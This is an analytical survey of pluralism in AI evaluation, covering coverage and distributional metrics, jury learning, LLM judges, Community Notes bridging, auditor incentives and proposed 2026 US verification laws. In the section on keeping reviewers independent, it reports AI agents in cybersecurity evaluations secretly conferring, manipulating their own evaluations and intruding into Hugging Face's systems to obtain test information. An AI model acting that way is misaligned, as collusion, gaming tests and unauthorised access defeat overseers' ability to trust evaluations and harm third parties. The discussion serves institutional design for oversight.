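A model shows Overton pluralism when it presents the whole range of reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of policies the public finds acceptable at a given time. If asked whether a doctor may withhold a distressing diagnosis, such a model would explain the patient's right to know, the wish to spare the patient distress, and compromises such as asking patients in advance how much they want to hear.

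Steerable pluralism means adopting a viewpoint on request. A student asking about deception would get an argument against it that a Kantian would recognise if they requested a strict Kantian's answer, and a comparison of its consequences if they requested a utilitarian's.

Distributional pluralism means that a model's answers match the spread of views in a population. If 70% of a country's adults think the doctor must speak, the model would say so in about 70% of its answers to the same question. This helps someone test a questionnaire before sending it out, but a patient who wants advice should not get an answer that depends on chance.

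These aims can conflict. A model that lists every view each time gives much the same answer to everyone, so it cannot also match how a population's views are split. Sorensen and colleagues gave multiple-choice surveys to models before and after they were trained as assistants, and found that training usually moved the answers further from people's. For one version of Llama 2, the distance from Japanese respondents rose from 0.40 to 0.55, where 0 is a perfect match. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* offers a more reassuring explanation for a similar loss of variety in open-ended answers. The assistants dropped irrelevant material and gave longer answers, each covering what the original model had spread over several attempts. This cannot explain the survey results, because a model choosing one option cannot combine views.

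The hardest step in Overton pluralism is deciding which answers are reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. Under the second condition, the claim that vaccines cause autism would count as reasonable wherever enough people believed it. Sorensen and colleagues allow further restrictions, for example for safety. They also recognise the risk of false balance and suggest that models state how well supported each answer is. Somebody has to judge that support, so Overton pluralism needs a standard of evidence as well as a list of views.

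### Three kinds of benchmark

Sorensen and colleagues also describe three kinds of benchmark, which match the three aims only loosely.

A multi-objective benchmark reports a separate score for each objective. If one model scores 90 for accuracy and 60 for clarity, and another scores 80 for both, neither is better on both measures, so both stay at the top of the table. A buyer who needs a single ranking can choose how to weight the scores, but the weights are visible and other buyers can choose different ones.

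A trade-off steerable benchmark tests whether one model can change how it balances values on request, for instance by becoming more cautious when a user gives more weight to avoiding harm than to being helpful. This assumes that people can trade one value against another at some rate. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that many value pluralists deny this.

A jury-pluralistic benchmark records how much each member of a chosen group likes an answer, then combines the scores with a formula called a welfare function. One family of formulas is

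w = ((1/n) Σ jᵢ^(1−α))^(1/(1−α))

where jᵢ is juror i's score, n is the number of jurors, and α sets how much the formula favours the least satisfied. When α is 0, w is the ordinary average. As α approaches 1, w becomes the geometric mean, the nth root of the scores multiplied together. As α grows without limit, w becomes the lowest score.

Suppose three jurors give one answer 9, 9 and 1, and another answer 6, 6 and 5.

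| Formula | Scores 9, 9, 1 | Scores 6, 6, 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average (α = 0) | 6.3 | 5.7 |
| Geometric mean (α = 1) | 4.3 | 5.6 |
| Lowest score (α → ∞) | 1 | 5 |

The formula for combining jurors' scores can change which answer wins, even when the scores stay the same. Averaging lets a contented majority outvote someone who finds an answer intolerable. Ranking answers by their lowest score protects that person, but it also lets one unreasonable juror veto an answer. A developer who consults a thousand people therefore still applies the developer's own standard when choosing the formula.

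### Whose views, and how many of them

In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a later survey of 70 works, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) keep the three aims but also require a choice of whose judgements define success. The group can be a whole population, a country or region, or a subgroup such as women over 60. They found no eligible study that measured Overton pluralism separately for countries or subgroups. Researchers who measure coverage therefore know little about which views nearly everyone finds reasonable and which only some groups do.

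The best-known test of coverage, *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2026), evaluated eight models on 60 questions using a sample of 1,208 people chosen to represent the United States. The test groups people by opinion on each question and counts a group as covered if its members, on average, feel well enough represented by the answer. Models scored between 0.35 and 0.41 on average, where 1 would mean covering every group. According to *Coordinates of Capability* (2026), models with higher coverage tended to be rated less politically neutral, so a centrist answer can leave many people feeling unrepresented.

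Poole-Dayan and colleagues also offer an automated version, in which an LLM judge predicts how people would rate an answer. Its ranking of models correlated at 0.88 with the ranking from human ratings, but they present it as a stand-in between human studies, not a replacement for them. An LLM judge is least reliable on views that are rare in its training data, and those are the most important views for a test of coverage to detect.

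A model can raise its coverage by listing more views, even if nobody holds some of them. Wu and Bodhwani therefore pair coverage with validity, the share of the model's views that people in the chosen group support. If people hold four views and a model lists six, including three of those four, its coverage is 75% and its validity 50%. Validity falls when a model invents positions, but a false belief with enough supporters still counts as valid.

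Both figures also depend on what counts as one view. Gemini's book reviews, described earlier, did well when Majer and colleagues counted subjects and badly when they counted overall perspectives. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) tries to avoid this problem by comparing models' writing with individual people's responses, without fixing categories beforehand.

Coverage can also depend on what the user has said. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* breaks real online discussions into separate claims and checks how many a model mentions. Models mentioned fewer claims once the user had revealed a belief. Users often reveal their opinions, and a test whose prompts never include them would miss this effect.

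### Scoring a 60 to 40 split

Suppose 100 people judge whether a joke is offensive, with 60 saying yes and 40 saying no. One model always answers yes, while another answers yes 55% of the time and no 45%.

The usual method takes the majority's answer as the correct one, so the first model scores 100% and the second 55%. A distributional test instead measures how far each model's answers are from the raters'. The total variation distance between two distributions P and Q is

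½ Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|

The first model's distance is ½(|1 − 0.6| + |0 − 0.4|), or 0.40, and the second model's is ½(|0.55 − 0.6| + |0.45 − 0.4|), or 0.05. The ranking reverses, although the models and raters are the same.

| Measure | Always yes | Yes 55% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the majority label | 100% | 55% |
| Distance from the raters' distribution | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Agreement with a rater chosen at random | 60% | 51% |

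The first model does better again in the last row. A model that does not know which rater it is being compared with does best by always giving the most common answer. It would have to predict which raters disagree with the majority to score above 60%.

Small distances need caution. If the 100 raters are a random sample, the standard error of the 60% figure is about five percentage points, so the second model may match the wider population perfectly. Wu and Bodhwani give two further reasons not to rely on one number. First, if people split 70%, 20% and 10% among three answers and a model splits 70%, 30% and 0%, the distance is only 0.10, but the model has dropped a view held by one person in ten. Second, if two equal-sized groups choose "yes" 80% and 20% of the time, a model that swaps the groups' views matches the combined population exactly but is off by 0.60 for each group.

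### Why a proof is different

The raters' split is a sensible target for the joke, because whether people find it offensive is a fact about them. It is a poor target when the right answer doesn't depend on the raters, as with the validity of a proof. Suppose the 100 people are judging a proof with a subtle gap, and 60 accept it. A model that copies their mistake by calling the proof valid 60% of the time gets a perfect score, a distance of 0. A model that has found the gap and always calls the proof invalid scores worse, with a distance of 0.60.

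Choosing better raters would help, since most specialists who checked every line would reject the proof. But their votes would be useful only as evidence of whether each step follows, which a proof checker can test directly.

Sorensen and colleagues distinguish correct answers from merely reasonable ones, which ought to prevent this misuse. However, they count an answer as correct if it can be conclusively verified or an overwhelming majority of people from different backgrounds would agree with it. For proofs, only verification should count, because nearly everyone can overlook the same gap.

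Disagreement about a proof is still worth recording. The 40 people who rejected it may be able to point to the faulty step, and if they are all wrong, the proof may be badly explained. Sorensen and colleagues also list proof writing among the tasks where a developer may want several approaches. A benchmark could therefore reward a model for giving three different valid proofs that there are infinitely many primes. Mathematicians could then disagree about which is most illuminating, and a report could keep their opinions without using a vote to decide whether the proofs are valid.

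### Keeping each person's judgement

The aim of perspectivist evaluation is to predict who dissents. In *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024) describe it as treating disagreement between annotators as information, rather than minimising it as is usual. It is one remedy for the loss of dissent that Fazelpour and Fleisher call perspectival homogenisation.

Combining labels can hide disagreement between the people who gave them. In an example from *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025), four people rated how close "Have you seen an alien craft?" and "Have you ever seen an alien?" are in meaning, on a scale from −5 to 5. Two thought the questions meant much the same and gave ratings of 5 and 4, while the other two disagreed and gave −1 and −3. The average is 1.25, which indicates a slight similarity that none of the four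 reported.

Leonardelli and colleagues ran a competition with two tasks: predicting the distribution of labels and predicting each annotator's own label. The data covered sarcasm, irony, paraphrase and whether one sentence implies another. For ratings on a scale, larger errors were penalised more, so predicting −3 for someone who chose 5 scored worse than predicting 4.

The three teams that best predicted distributions first predicted individuals' labels, then added up the results. For the overall winner, examples of a person's earlier labels greatly improved predictions, while age, gender and other demographic details made almost no difference. Another team, which used a smaller kind of model, found nationality and ethnicity helpful. The winner's result is a reason not to assume that one member of a group can speak for the rest.

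Predicting individuals' labels was still hard. In the irony task, for which 506 people had labelled posts in nine languages, the winning team's predictions were wrong 28.9% of the time, compared with 31.6% for always giving the most common label. No other team did significantly better than that rule. Everyone in the test data had also appeared in the training data, so the competition did not show whether a system could predict the judgements of people who were not in its training data.

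An evaluation that keeps every label also keeps the mistaken ones. The project that produced one of the competition's datasets had a way to find them. Four annotators labelled pairs of sentences and explained their choices, then judged whether each label and explanation, including their own, made sense. An annotator could therefore reject a careless label but accept one they would not have chosen. The competition used only the first round of labels, but an evaluator might be able to use a second round like this to remove errors while keeping minority labels.

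### Choosing the jury

A record of individual judgements does not settle what a system should do when it has to act. A social network, for example, must either remove a comment or leave it up. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) argues that this decision depends on who would object and why, as well as how many people would.

Their system learns to predict how each annotator in a dataset would rate a new comment. A moderator then specifies a jury, such as six men and six women, divided equally among four ethnic groups. The system draws annotators who fit the description, predicts each one's rating and averages the ratings. It repeats the draw many times and takes the median result, so that one unusual jury does not decide the outcome. The moderator can change the jury to suit the subject, for example by including more people who are religious when a comment is about religion.

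Eighteen moderators of online communities designed juries for judging toxic comments. Their juries had 2.9 times as many non-white members and 31.5 times as many non-binary members as the juries implied by a large existing dataset. Using these juries changed 14% of the system's decisions. The system's predictions of jurors' ratings were off by an average of 0.62 points, compared with 1.05 for a standard model trained on combined labels.

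Every classifier trained on people's labels has a jury of some kind, usually one that nobody chose deliberately. Jury learning makes the choice visible, so others can object to it, but it does not determine who should choose. A company could try several juries and keep the one whose verdicts suited it, which would be evaluator shopping inside a single system. The software can also find the smallest change to a jury that would reverse a decision. Moderators could use this to identify contested cases, but they could also misuse it to get the result they want.

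The jurors are also predictions of real people's judgments. Those people never see the comment, so they cannot discuss it or change their minds after hearing an argument. If the system predicts someone's judgment wrongly, that person has no way of knowing.

### The range of readings and the support for each

Counting and predicting opinions doesn't measure how good the reasons for them are. A common view can have weaker arguments or evidence behind it than a rare one. Hershcovich and colleagues propose that literary scholars evaluating a model's interpretation of a text judge how common it is separately from how well it is supported.

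The scholars would make three judgements about an interpretation: whether it contains identifiable errors, such as an invented quotation; how well it supports its conclusion with accurate evidence and deals with alternatives; and how plausible they find it. A scholar who connects the "new Jerusalem" in the Karen Blixen story discussed earlier with the old woman's approaching death could still give high marks for support to an essay that finds the image comic. An essay that relied on a passage Blixen never wrote would fail, even if many readers liked its conclusion.

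The report would keep each scholar's marks and reasons. This would show whether three scholars are each unsure or each certain of something different, which an average would hide. When readings exclude one another, a scholar could divide 100% among them. The comic and mortal readings can both be right, so each would get its own mark.

The proposal handles false balance better than counting opinions does, because a view needs evidence as well as supporters to score well. It also suits disputes among historians about the causes of a war. It would add little in mathematics, because a theorem with complete support is proved.

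The main doubt is whether people can judge how well a claim is supported without being swayed by whether they agree with it, since people tend to find arguments for their own side more convincing. Hershcovich and colleagues say that how reliably people can separate the two still needs testing, and they have no results yet. They also acknowledge that scholars share conventions that can exclude other voices, so they want critics to be able to challenge the criteria as well as the marks.

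### Three LLM judges and one vote

In *Polistemics*, Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues (2026) applied some of these ideas to questions about elections. They asked GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.6 Flash where parties in the 2025 German and Dutch elections stood on particular policies. In one version of the test, each model received a passage giving the party's position and reasons. In others, the passage was missing, vague, contradicted by another passage, hidden among irrelevant ones, or replaced with an opposing party's position.

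Three smaller models, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5, judged the answers by replying yes or no to up to 13 questions, such as whether an answer added unsupported claims, praised the party or softened its language. The majority verdict decided each question. In the German tests, the models scored 97% when the evidence was clear. When it was contradictory, they scored 80%, and GPT and Qwen often accepted whichever passage came first.

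The design reports results separately, so a reader who cares more about invented claims than about tone can look up those results. Peters and colleagues also separate description from scoring. A judge reports only whether an answer expresses doubt, and a published rule then counts doubt as good when the evidence is vague and bad when the evidence is clear. Someone who disagreed with the rule could apply a different one to the same descriptions.

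The majority vote discards the dissenting judge's verdict. This hardly matters on most questions about impartiality, because the judges nearly always agreed. But they were unanimous only 76% of the time on whether an answer had softened a party's language, so the majority overruled one of them in about a quarter of cases. The strictest judge failed about 17% of answers on this question and the most lenient about 9%. What counts as softening is partly a matter of taste, and a supporter of the party might well have agreed with the overruled judge. The final score doesn't show this disagreement, though Peters and colleagues do report how often the judges agreed.

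A vote also cannot remove mistakes that the judges share, and LLM judges share many. No people checked these verdicts. Gemini had also rewritten the parties' statements into a standard form before judging answers based on them. The rewriting roughly doubled how often intensifying words such as "massive" and "strict" appeared. An answer that happened to restore a party's original tone could therefore fail for softening the rewritten statement. Peters and colleagues found almost no link between how much a statement had been lengthened and whether answers passed. They rely only on comparisons between parties and conditions, which seems right.

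Reporting how the judges split on each question, with examples of the disputed answers, would recover most of the information lost in the vote. This would take almost no extra work, since the judges have already given their verdicts.

### Control over the questions

*AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (Mushkani, 2026) distinguishes outcome pluralism, which is variety in a system's answers, from procedural pluralism, in which the people affected have some power over the categories, the evidence, how judgements are combined and later revisions. The parties whose language the judges assessed did not choose the 13 questions, but they had worked with citizens and researchers on the official voting guides that the policy statements came from.

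A system can have the first without much of the second. In one project Mushkani discusses, community organisations helped to train a model that generates images of public spaces. Participants suggested 634 concepts, and workshops reduced them to six criteria, including safety and comfort. People then compared pairs of images on these criteria, and the majority's choices were used as training preferences. The trained model's images won more comparisons than the original's. But participants had often judged two images equal, perhaps because the images were alike, because each had different strengths, or because a picture didn't show enough to decide. The training method needed a winner and a loser in each pair, so it could not represent any of these answers.

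Mushkani also distinguishes between degrees of power. People who are consulted can comment on a rubric, people with a right of appeal can require a named person to respond, and people with a veto can stop its use. Publishing a rubric gives people none of these powers. A hospital's rubric for the doctor's dilemma might describe every moral view fairly and still define "harm" as distress measured a week later. Patients who cared more about losing the chance to say goodbye would need the power to change that definition, because adding more answers or raters would not change it.

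Procedural pluralism does not require accepting every view. Mushkani would exclude views that deny other people equal standing or enable targeted harm, such as a definition of a safe street that treats the presence of a marginalised group as a danger. Whoever excludes a view should record the view, why it was excluded and who decided, preserve any dissent where that is safe, and allow an appeal. The same kind of record would work for an excluded factual claim, such as the one about vaccines and autism, with the evidence as the reason.

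Someone must still make a final decision, and whoever hears the appeal will apply a standard too. Mushkani proposes treating decisions as provisional, with public reasons and a way to reopen them. Nobody has yet tested whether the framework improves decisions, and taking part takes people's time, often without pay. Asking for that time is easier to justify for a hospital's rubric on honesty than for a program that checks arithmetic.

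## Institutions that could keep evaluation plural

A company can publish a pluralistic rubric and drop it a month later. Whether evaluation stays plural therefore depends on who employs the evaluators, who pays them and who can overrule them. Some institutions limit the power of a dominant evaluator. Others reduce the errors that evaluators share, or protect minority views when verdicts are combined. Few have a record of judging AI answers, so much of the evidence comes from factory audits, bond ratings and social media.

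### Several bodies and the risk of capture

*Truthful AI* (2021), by Owain Evans and colleagues, proposes that AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when the system could feasibly have known this. Evaluation bodies could apply this standard by testing and certifying systems before release, or by adjudicating complaints about particular statements afterwards. Certification can cover many answers but only under test conditions, while adjudication covers only the real answers that somebody complains about. Neither would easily detect a narrowing of the range of arguments that systems present, because readers seldom complain that an argument is missing if they have never heard it.

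Having several bodies protects against the mistakes of one, but it also gives a party or a company more bodies to try to capture. Suppose each of five bodies independently has a 10% chance of being captured. The chance that at least one is captured is 41%, but the chance that three or more are is under 1%. Extra bodies are therefore safer if developers must satisfy most of them, and more dangerous if approval from any one is enough. The calculation fails if the same government pressures all five.

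*Truthful AI* describes one alternative, a decentralised body modelled on Wikipedia, open-source software projects or prediction markets, where people bet on future events. Thousands of scattered contributors are harder to capture than one office. Critics object that people already accuse Wikipedia and universities of political bias. They add that software projects and prediction markets work because mistakes soon show, when a program crashes or a predicted event fails to happen. No event will settle why two social groups have different incomes. Defenders can reply that bias is a matter of degree, and that most of what people ask an AI isn't political. Both points seem right, but decentralised bodies still have their best record on questions whose answers are easy to check, where a single evaluator is least worrying.

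### Private regulators with public licences

In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed a market in regulation. A government sets the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum accident rate, and licenses several private regulators. AI companies must buy the services of one, but can choose which. The regulators compete on price and on methods, such as better tests or complaint procedures. They are not meant to compete on outcomes, because the government holds them all to the same ones.

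*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) presents its model as a way to avoid both rigid government rules and too much delegation to industry. Officials would not need to know the latest testing techniques, and companies would not write their own rules. An earlier version (2023) adds that private regulators could tailor their services to governments that want different outcomes, but concedes that the model will not work in all circumstances.

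The proposal addresses the narrowing that comes from relying on one official method. If one regulator's test wrongly fails a sound medical answer, a developer can go to another regulator with a better test. But the regulators would still share a single standard for the outcome. A shared standard is reasonable for an accident rate but much less so for "accuracy about national history", where a government could decide the answers by defining the outcome.

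The market also works only if officials can tell when a regulator is failing. If they can't, the easiest way for a regulator to win customers is to ask less of them. Hadfield herself does not think markets are enough. In *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, she and Freedman argue that government can do some things that private governance cannot.

### Who chooses and pays the evaluator

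Credit ratings became less accurate after competition between the agencies increased, as described earlier. An older change suggests that who pays the agencies also affects ratings, even when their number stays the same. In the early 1970s, Moody's charged the companies that issued bonds, while Standard & Poor's still charged investors. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, found that Standard & Poor's then gave lower ratings than Moody's to the same bonds. After Standard & Poor's began charging issuers in 1974, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared.

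The best evidence on how to correct this comes from an experiment with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues describe in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. For about half of the more than 400 plants in the study, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other engineers then repeated some of the measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate readings.

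Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air; the true figure was 59%. Many of their readings fell just below the limit. Auditors in the reformed system were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied, and the plants they audited cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much random assignment would achieve without the repeated measurements or the central fund.

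An AI version could assign each developer an evaluator from a licensed pool, pay the evaluators from a levy on all developers, and have a second team repeat a sample of the tests. The penalties for false reports would need to be large enough that lying is unprofitable on average. If the second team checks a fifth of the reports and always recognises a false one, an evaluator who gains $1 million by lying would have to lose more than $5 million when caught.

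This remedy suits questions such as whether a safeguard stops a model from explaining how to make nerve gas, because a second team can run the same test. On the doctor's dilemma, it could make narrowing worse. A second evaluator's disagreement would not show that the first was wrong, and a bonus for matching the second verdict would reward evaluators for guessing the prevailing opinion. Random assignment and central payment are still useful there, since they remove the developer's influence without rewarding agreement.

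The Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes compulsory liability insurance instead. An insurer that underestimates a risk loses money, so it has a reason to assess the risk carefully. But this incentive applies only to harms that lead to claims. If every chatbot leaves out the same explanation of a war, nobody sues. A large enough catastrophe could also bankrupt the insurer before it paid.

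### Bridging and Community Notes

Independent payment does not help when one faction supplies most of the evaluators. Bridging combines judgements in a way that favours whatever people who usually disagree both endorse. Its best-known use is Community Notes, where volunteers on the social network X propose corrections to misleading posts. Other volunteers rate each note, and the public sees it only if it scores high enough.

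The core of the algorithm, which Twitter's researchers published in 2022, predicts the rating that user u gives to note n as

r = m + aᵤ + aₙ + fᵤ fₙ

where m is the overall average, aᵤ is how generous the user tends to be, and fᵤ and fₙ are the positions of the user and the note on a scale of viewpoints. Nobody tells the program what the viewpoints are. It finds the scale by looking for users who tend to like and dislike the same notes. The product fᵤfₙ accounts for people liking notes that suit their side, and aₙ is the approval left over. The program also penalises large values of aₙ more heavily than large viewpoint values, so it attributes approval to viewpoint where it can. In the published version, a note generally needed an aₙ of at least 0.40.

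Suppose raters fall into two camps, with viewpoints of 1 and −1, and 80 of the 100 people who rate each note belong to the first camp. Let m + aᵤ be 0.2 for every rater, and ignore the penalties. The program then fits each camp's approval rate exactly, and aₙ is the average of the two rates minus 0.2.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Approval in the first camp | 95% | 70% |
| Approval in the second camp | 15% | 65% |
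| Share of all raters who approve | 79% | 69% |
| Bridging score aₙ | 0.35 | 0.475 |

Note A wins a simple vote, but it fails under bridging, and note B is published instead. In this example, the larger camp's size gives it no advantage because the score depends on each camp's approval rate.

The notes that pass seem to be accurate, at least on some subjects. Allen and colleagues (2024) checked 205 published notes about Covid-19 vaccines and judged 97.5% entirely accurate. The system performs less well on speed and coverage. Chuai and colleagues (2024) found no significant fall in engagement with misleading posts after its launch, and suggested that notes came too late to affect the first hours, when posts spread fastest. Slaughter and colleagues (2025) found that reposts fell by nearly half once a note appeared, but the reduction over a post's whole life was much smaller. The Center for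 Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group critical of X, examined 283 misleading posts about the 2024 American election for which volunteers had written accurate notes, and found that the public saw no note on 74% of them.

Some of those gaps follow from the method. If one camp refuses to accept a well-supported fact, a note stating that fact will fail, however good its sources. Bridging measures agreement across a divide, which is evidence of accuracy only when the two camps make different mistakes. American geologists of every political party rejected continental drift in 1930, so bridging across party lines would not have corrected their mistake.

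A developer could use the Community Notes bridging formula to combine human ratings of AI answers, which would stop the largest group of raters from deciding everything. But the formula would also favour answers that nobody much dislikes, so it might remove unusual ones even faster than averaging does. Community Notes avoids part of this problem because X publishes its data, including the notes that failed. An AI evaluator could likewise keep rejected answers and their ratings available, and use the score to decide what to show first.

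### Constitutions drafted by the public

Members of the public can also help write the standard. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans what principles a chatbot should follow. Participants used Polis, a website where people propose statements and vote on one another's. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes.

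Polis sorts voters into groups with similar voting records, and the project favoured statements that did well in every group. A statement's score is roughly the product of its approval rates in each group. If 90% of one group and 30% of the other approve a statement, it scores 0.27, while a statement with 65% and 60% approval scores 0.39. If the first group contains 70% of the voters, the first statement would have won an ordinary vote, with 72% approval overall to the second's 63.5%.

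About half of the resulting constitution overlapped with the one Anthropic's staff had written. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and impartiality, and on describing good behaviour instead of forbidding bad behaviour. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang and colleagues (2024) compared a model trained on the public's version with one trained on the company's. The two did equally well in tests of language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness, and their political opinions were much the same. The publicly guided model showed less social bias in all nine categories tested, including age and disability. On contentious subjects, it tended to recast the request in positive terms, while the other tended to refuse.

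This is good evidence that outsiders can change a model's behaviour without making it less capable, but weak evidence that they can make its answers more varied. The project replaced one constitution with another and did not measure the range of views in the answers. It also dropped statements that divided the groups, so the finished text omitted minority principles.

In Mushkani's terms, the project consulted people but gave them no veto, and Anthropic chose how to turn their statements into training principles. A public assembly would have more power if the company had to adopt its text or publish reasons for each change. But an assembly of Americans has no obvious claim to decide for users in Nigeria or Japan, and whoever selects its members can influence the result.

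### People who pass on knowledge

Most people learn about science from journalists, teachers and family doctors, who often correct one another. *Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?* argues that a central AI fact-checker could damage this arrangement. Its main argument is that designers face a circular problem. They can't know that the claims a program flags are false without knowing that the program is reliable, and they can't know that it is reliable without knowing that those claims are false.

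Independent checks can break the circle, as when a proof checker confirms a proof. For many public disputes, the usual approach is to rely on expert consensus, but *Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?* describes two problems with this. Experts sometimes accept a joint statement for practical reasons while keeping their objections, and the conclusions least likely to change, such as that the Sun is a star, seldom answer the questions that divide voters. The paper also notes that true information can mislead. European regulators received about one report of a death for every 100,000 doses of Covid-19 vaccine, but the vaccine did not necessarily cause those deaths. An evaluator that checked only whether the figure was accurate would miss how it could mislead.

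The alternative is to treat an AI system as one more intermediary, alongside the many people who contest one another's claims. This would protect against an error that all the models share, since a doctor with different experience may notice it. The case for this arrangement is philosophical and does not rest on experiments showing that people do better under it. It could also fail without anyone noticing if journalists, teachers and doctors all consult the same chatbot before they speak, because their agreement will look like independent confirmation.

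### A diverse set of AI systems

In *Multiplicity as an AI Governance Principle*, Shur-Ofry argues that the law should recognise that users should see several options and accounts, or at least learn that others exist. From experiments with ChatGPT on historical figures, television series and vegan food, she concluded that even reliable answers lean towards what is already popular, so rules about accuracy and transparency do not solve the problem. Her two remedies are variety built into a system's answers and a "second AI opinion", similar to a second opinion from another doctor.

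Consulting two developers' systems has an advantage over getting a longer answer from one, because no single developer decides which views are worth listing. A user who asks both about the First World War and gets different causes has a reason to investigate further. A developer can also find faults in its own evaluator by making the same comparison.

Buying systems from two companies may not provide a second opinion. Models from different companies write very similar answers, and nine LLM judges counted as about two independent ones. A public body that wanted variety could test how often systems fail on the same questions and buy a pair whose mistakes overlap less, even if neither ranks first. It would probably also need to support systems trained on different text or scored by different evaluators. That is expensive, and a weaker system would not be worth the cost if it added new errors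 without new knowledge. Users also have to notice when the answers differ and resolve the disagreement, which a patient in an emergency cannot do.

### Keeping reviewers independent

Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, proposes safeguards for an extreme case, a scientific community in which AI agents both write and review the papers. Reviewers should come from different operators and, where possible, different model families. The journal should record which model produced each judgement, so that people can trace shared errors later. Reviewers should also submit their assessments before seeing anyone else's. Otherwise a confident first opinion can spread through the panel, and the later reviews will add no evidence.

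A rule that AI judges must decide separately needs technical enforcement, because the judges may find ways to confer. Törnberg cites an incident in July 2026 involving about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation during OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations. The agents found an unauthorised channel, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and organised efforts to manipulate their own evaluations. About 700 of them took part in an intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get information about the tests.

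A published dissent preserves the overruled reviewer's reasons for later readers, so the minority view isn't lost in the vote. This takes little extra work if reviewers have already written their reasons down. An appeal goes further by letting somebody reverse the verdict. Törnberg warns that appeals can reproduce the original bias unless the people or agents who hear them are really independent. Appeals can also attract many weak complaints, so a body that promises to hear every one may examine none of them properly.

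Törnberg also proposes that reviewers judge whether a result is sound separately from whether it is important. Journals have long combined the two, partly because space was limited, and so rejected many replications and negative results. An AI evaluator could separate the two judgments by admitting every answer that meets a standard of evidence and using importance only to rank them. An unfamiliar but sound explanation would then stay in the record even if few people found it interesting.

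Expiry dates protect against a different failure, in which a standard survives because nobody gets round to changing it. If a rubric lapses after three years, its defenders have to make the case for it again. This takes effort even when the rubric is good, and the same people may renew it without re-examining it. A ten-year expiry date on the geology textbooks of 1930 would have achieved little, because most American geologists would still have rejected continental drift in 1940. Expiry dates work better when critics can choose some of the reviewers or when new evidence triggers an early review.

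Nobody yet knows how well these safeguards work together among AI agents. Törnberg, who runs MoltJournal, an experimental journal for such agents, proposes giving matched groups of agents the same tasks under different rules. Researchers could plant known errors in papers and see whether separate assessment or open discussion finds more of them. They should also measure how many unusual but sound papers each arrangement rejects, since a strict panel could do well on the error test by rejecting almost everything.

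### The proposals of 2026

American legislators are considering some of these institutions, but mainly to address catastrophic risks rather than the quality of ordinary answers. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill, would require the largest AI developers to retain a licensed independent verification organisation. It was introduced on 23 July and referred to committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Anthropic circulated a rival draft, which Politico published in October.

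| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who may evaluate | Organisations that the Commerce Department licenses | Organisations that register with the department and certify themselves |
| Safeguards against conflicts | Disclosure of funding, and proof of independence from the industry | Developers may pay, but not according to the result |
| If an evaluator finds an imminent catastrophic risk | It must tell the department within 72 hours | It must tell the department within 72 hours |
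| Who can block a model | The Commerce Secretary, for limited periods | A federal court, if the department persuades it |

*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) quotes the lawyer Charlie Bullock, who predicts that unlicensed evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". The evidence from bond ratings and Gujarat supports that worry. The draft bill would also require the court to consider how blocking a model would harm its developer and users, but would not require it to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

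Anthropic has conceded part of the criticism of its draft AI safety bill. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company will rewrite the wording that overrides state laws. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's head of federal affairs as saying that the draft did not contain everything the company would like to see in law. There is also a case for involving a court, because an official who could act alone to block any model might use that power against a company that had displeased the government.

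Licensing verifiers may reduce pluralism, a drawback its supporters mention less often. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), an applicant must submit a plan with its benchmarks and methods, and the official in charge must find every element adequate. Applicants may therefore copy a plan that has already succeeded. But an official must revoke a licence if new technology makes the verifier's methods obsolete, which gives verifiers a reason to keep experimenting. The bill also requires an annual report on whether verifiers are still independent of the industry, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office.

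Neither proposal adopts the full Gujarat remedy, since developers would still select and pay their evaluators. Verifiers could have an especially strong incentive to please their clients, because the duty to retain a verifier applies only to developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending on AI over three years. Very few companies are that large, so a verifier that lost one client might lose much of its income. By contrast, Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports industry pushback against an earlier draft and quotes a complaint about its "aggressive auditing regime".

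Connecticut already has a law, SB 5, that takes effect in stages between October 2026 and January 2028, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five*. The Institute for Law & AI explains that the law's pilot scheme lets a state department approve up to five verifiers. A developer that earns their certification will have an advantage in court but not complete protection from liability. The scheme could supply the first real evidence on whether AI verifiers become lax when they compete. A similar Californian bill failed, and Virginia has ordered a study.

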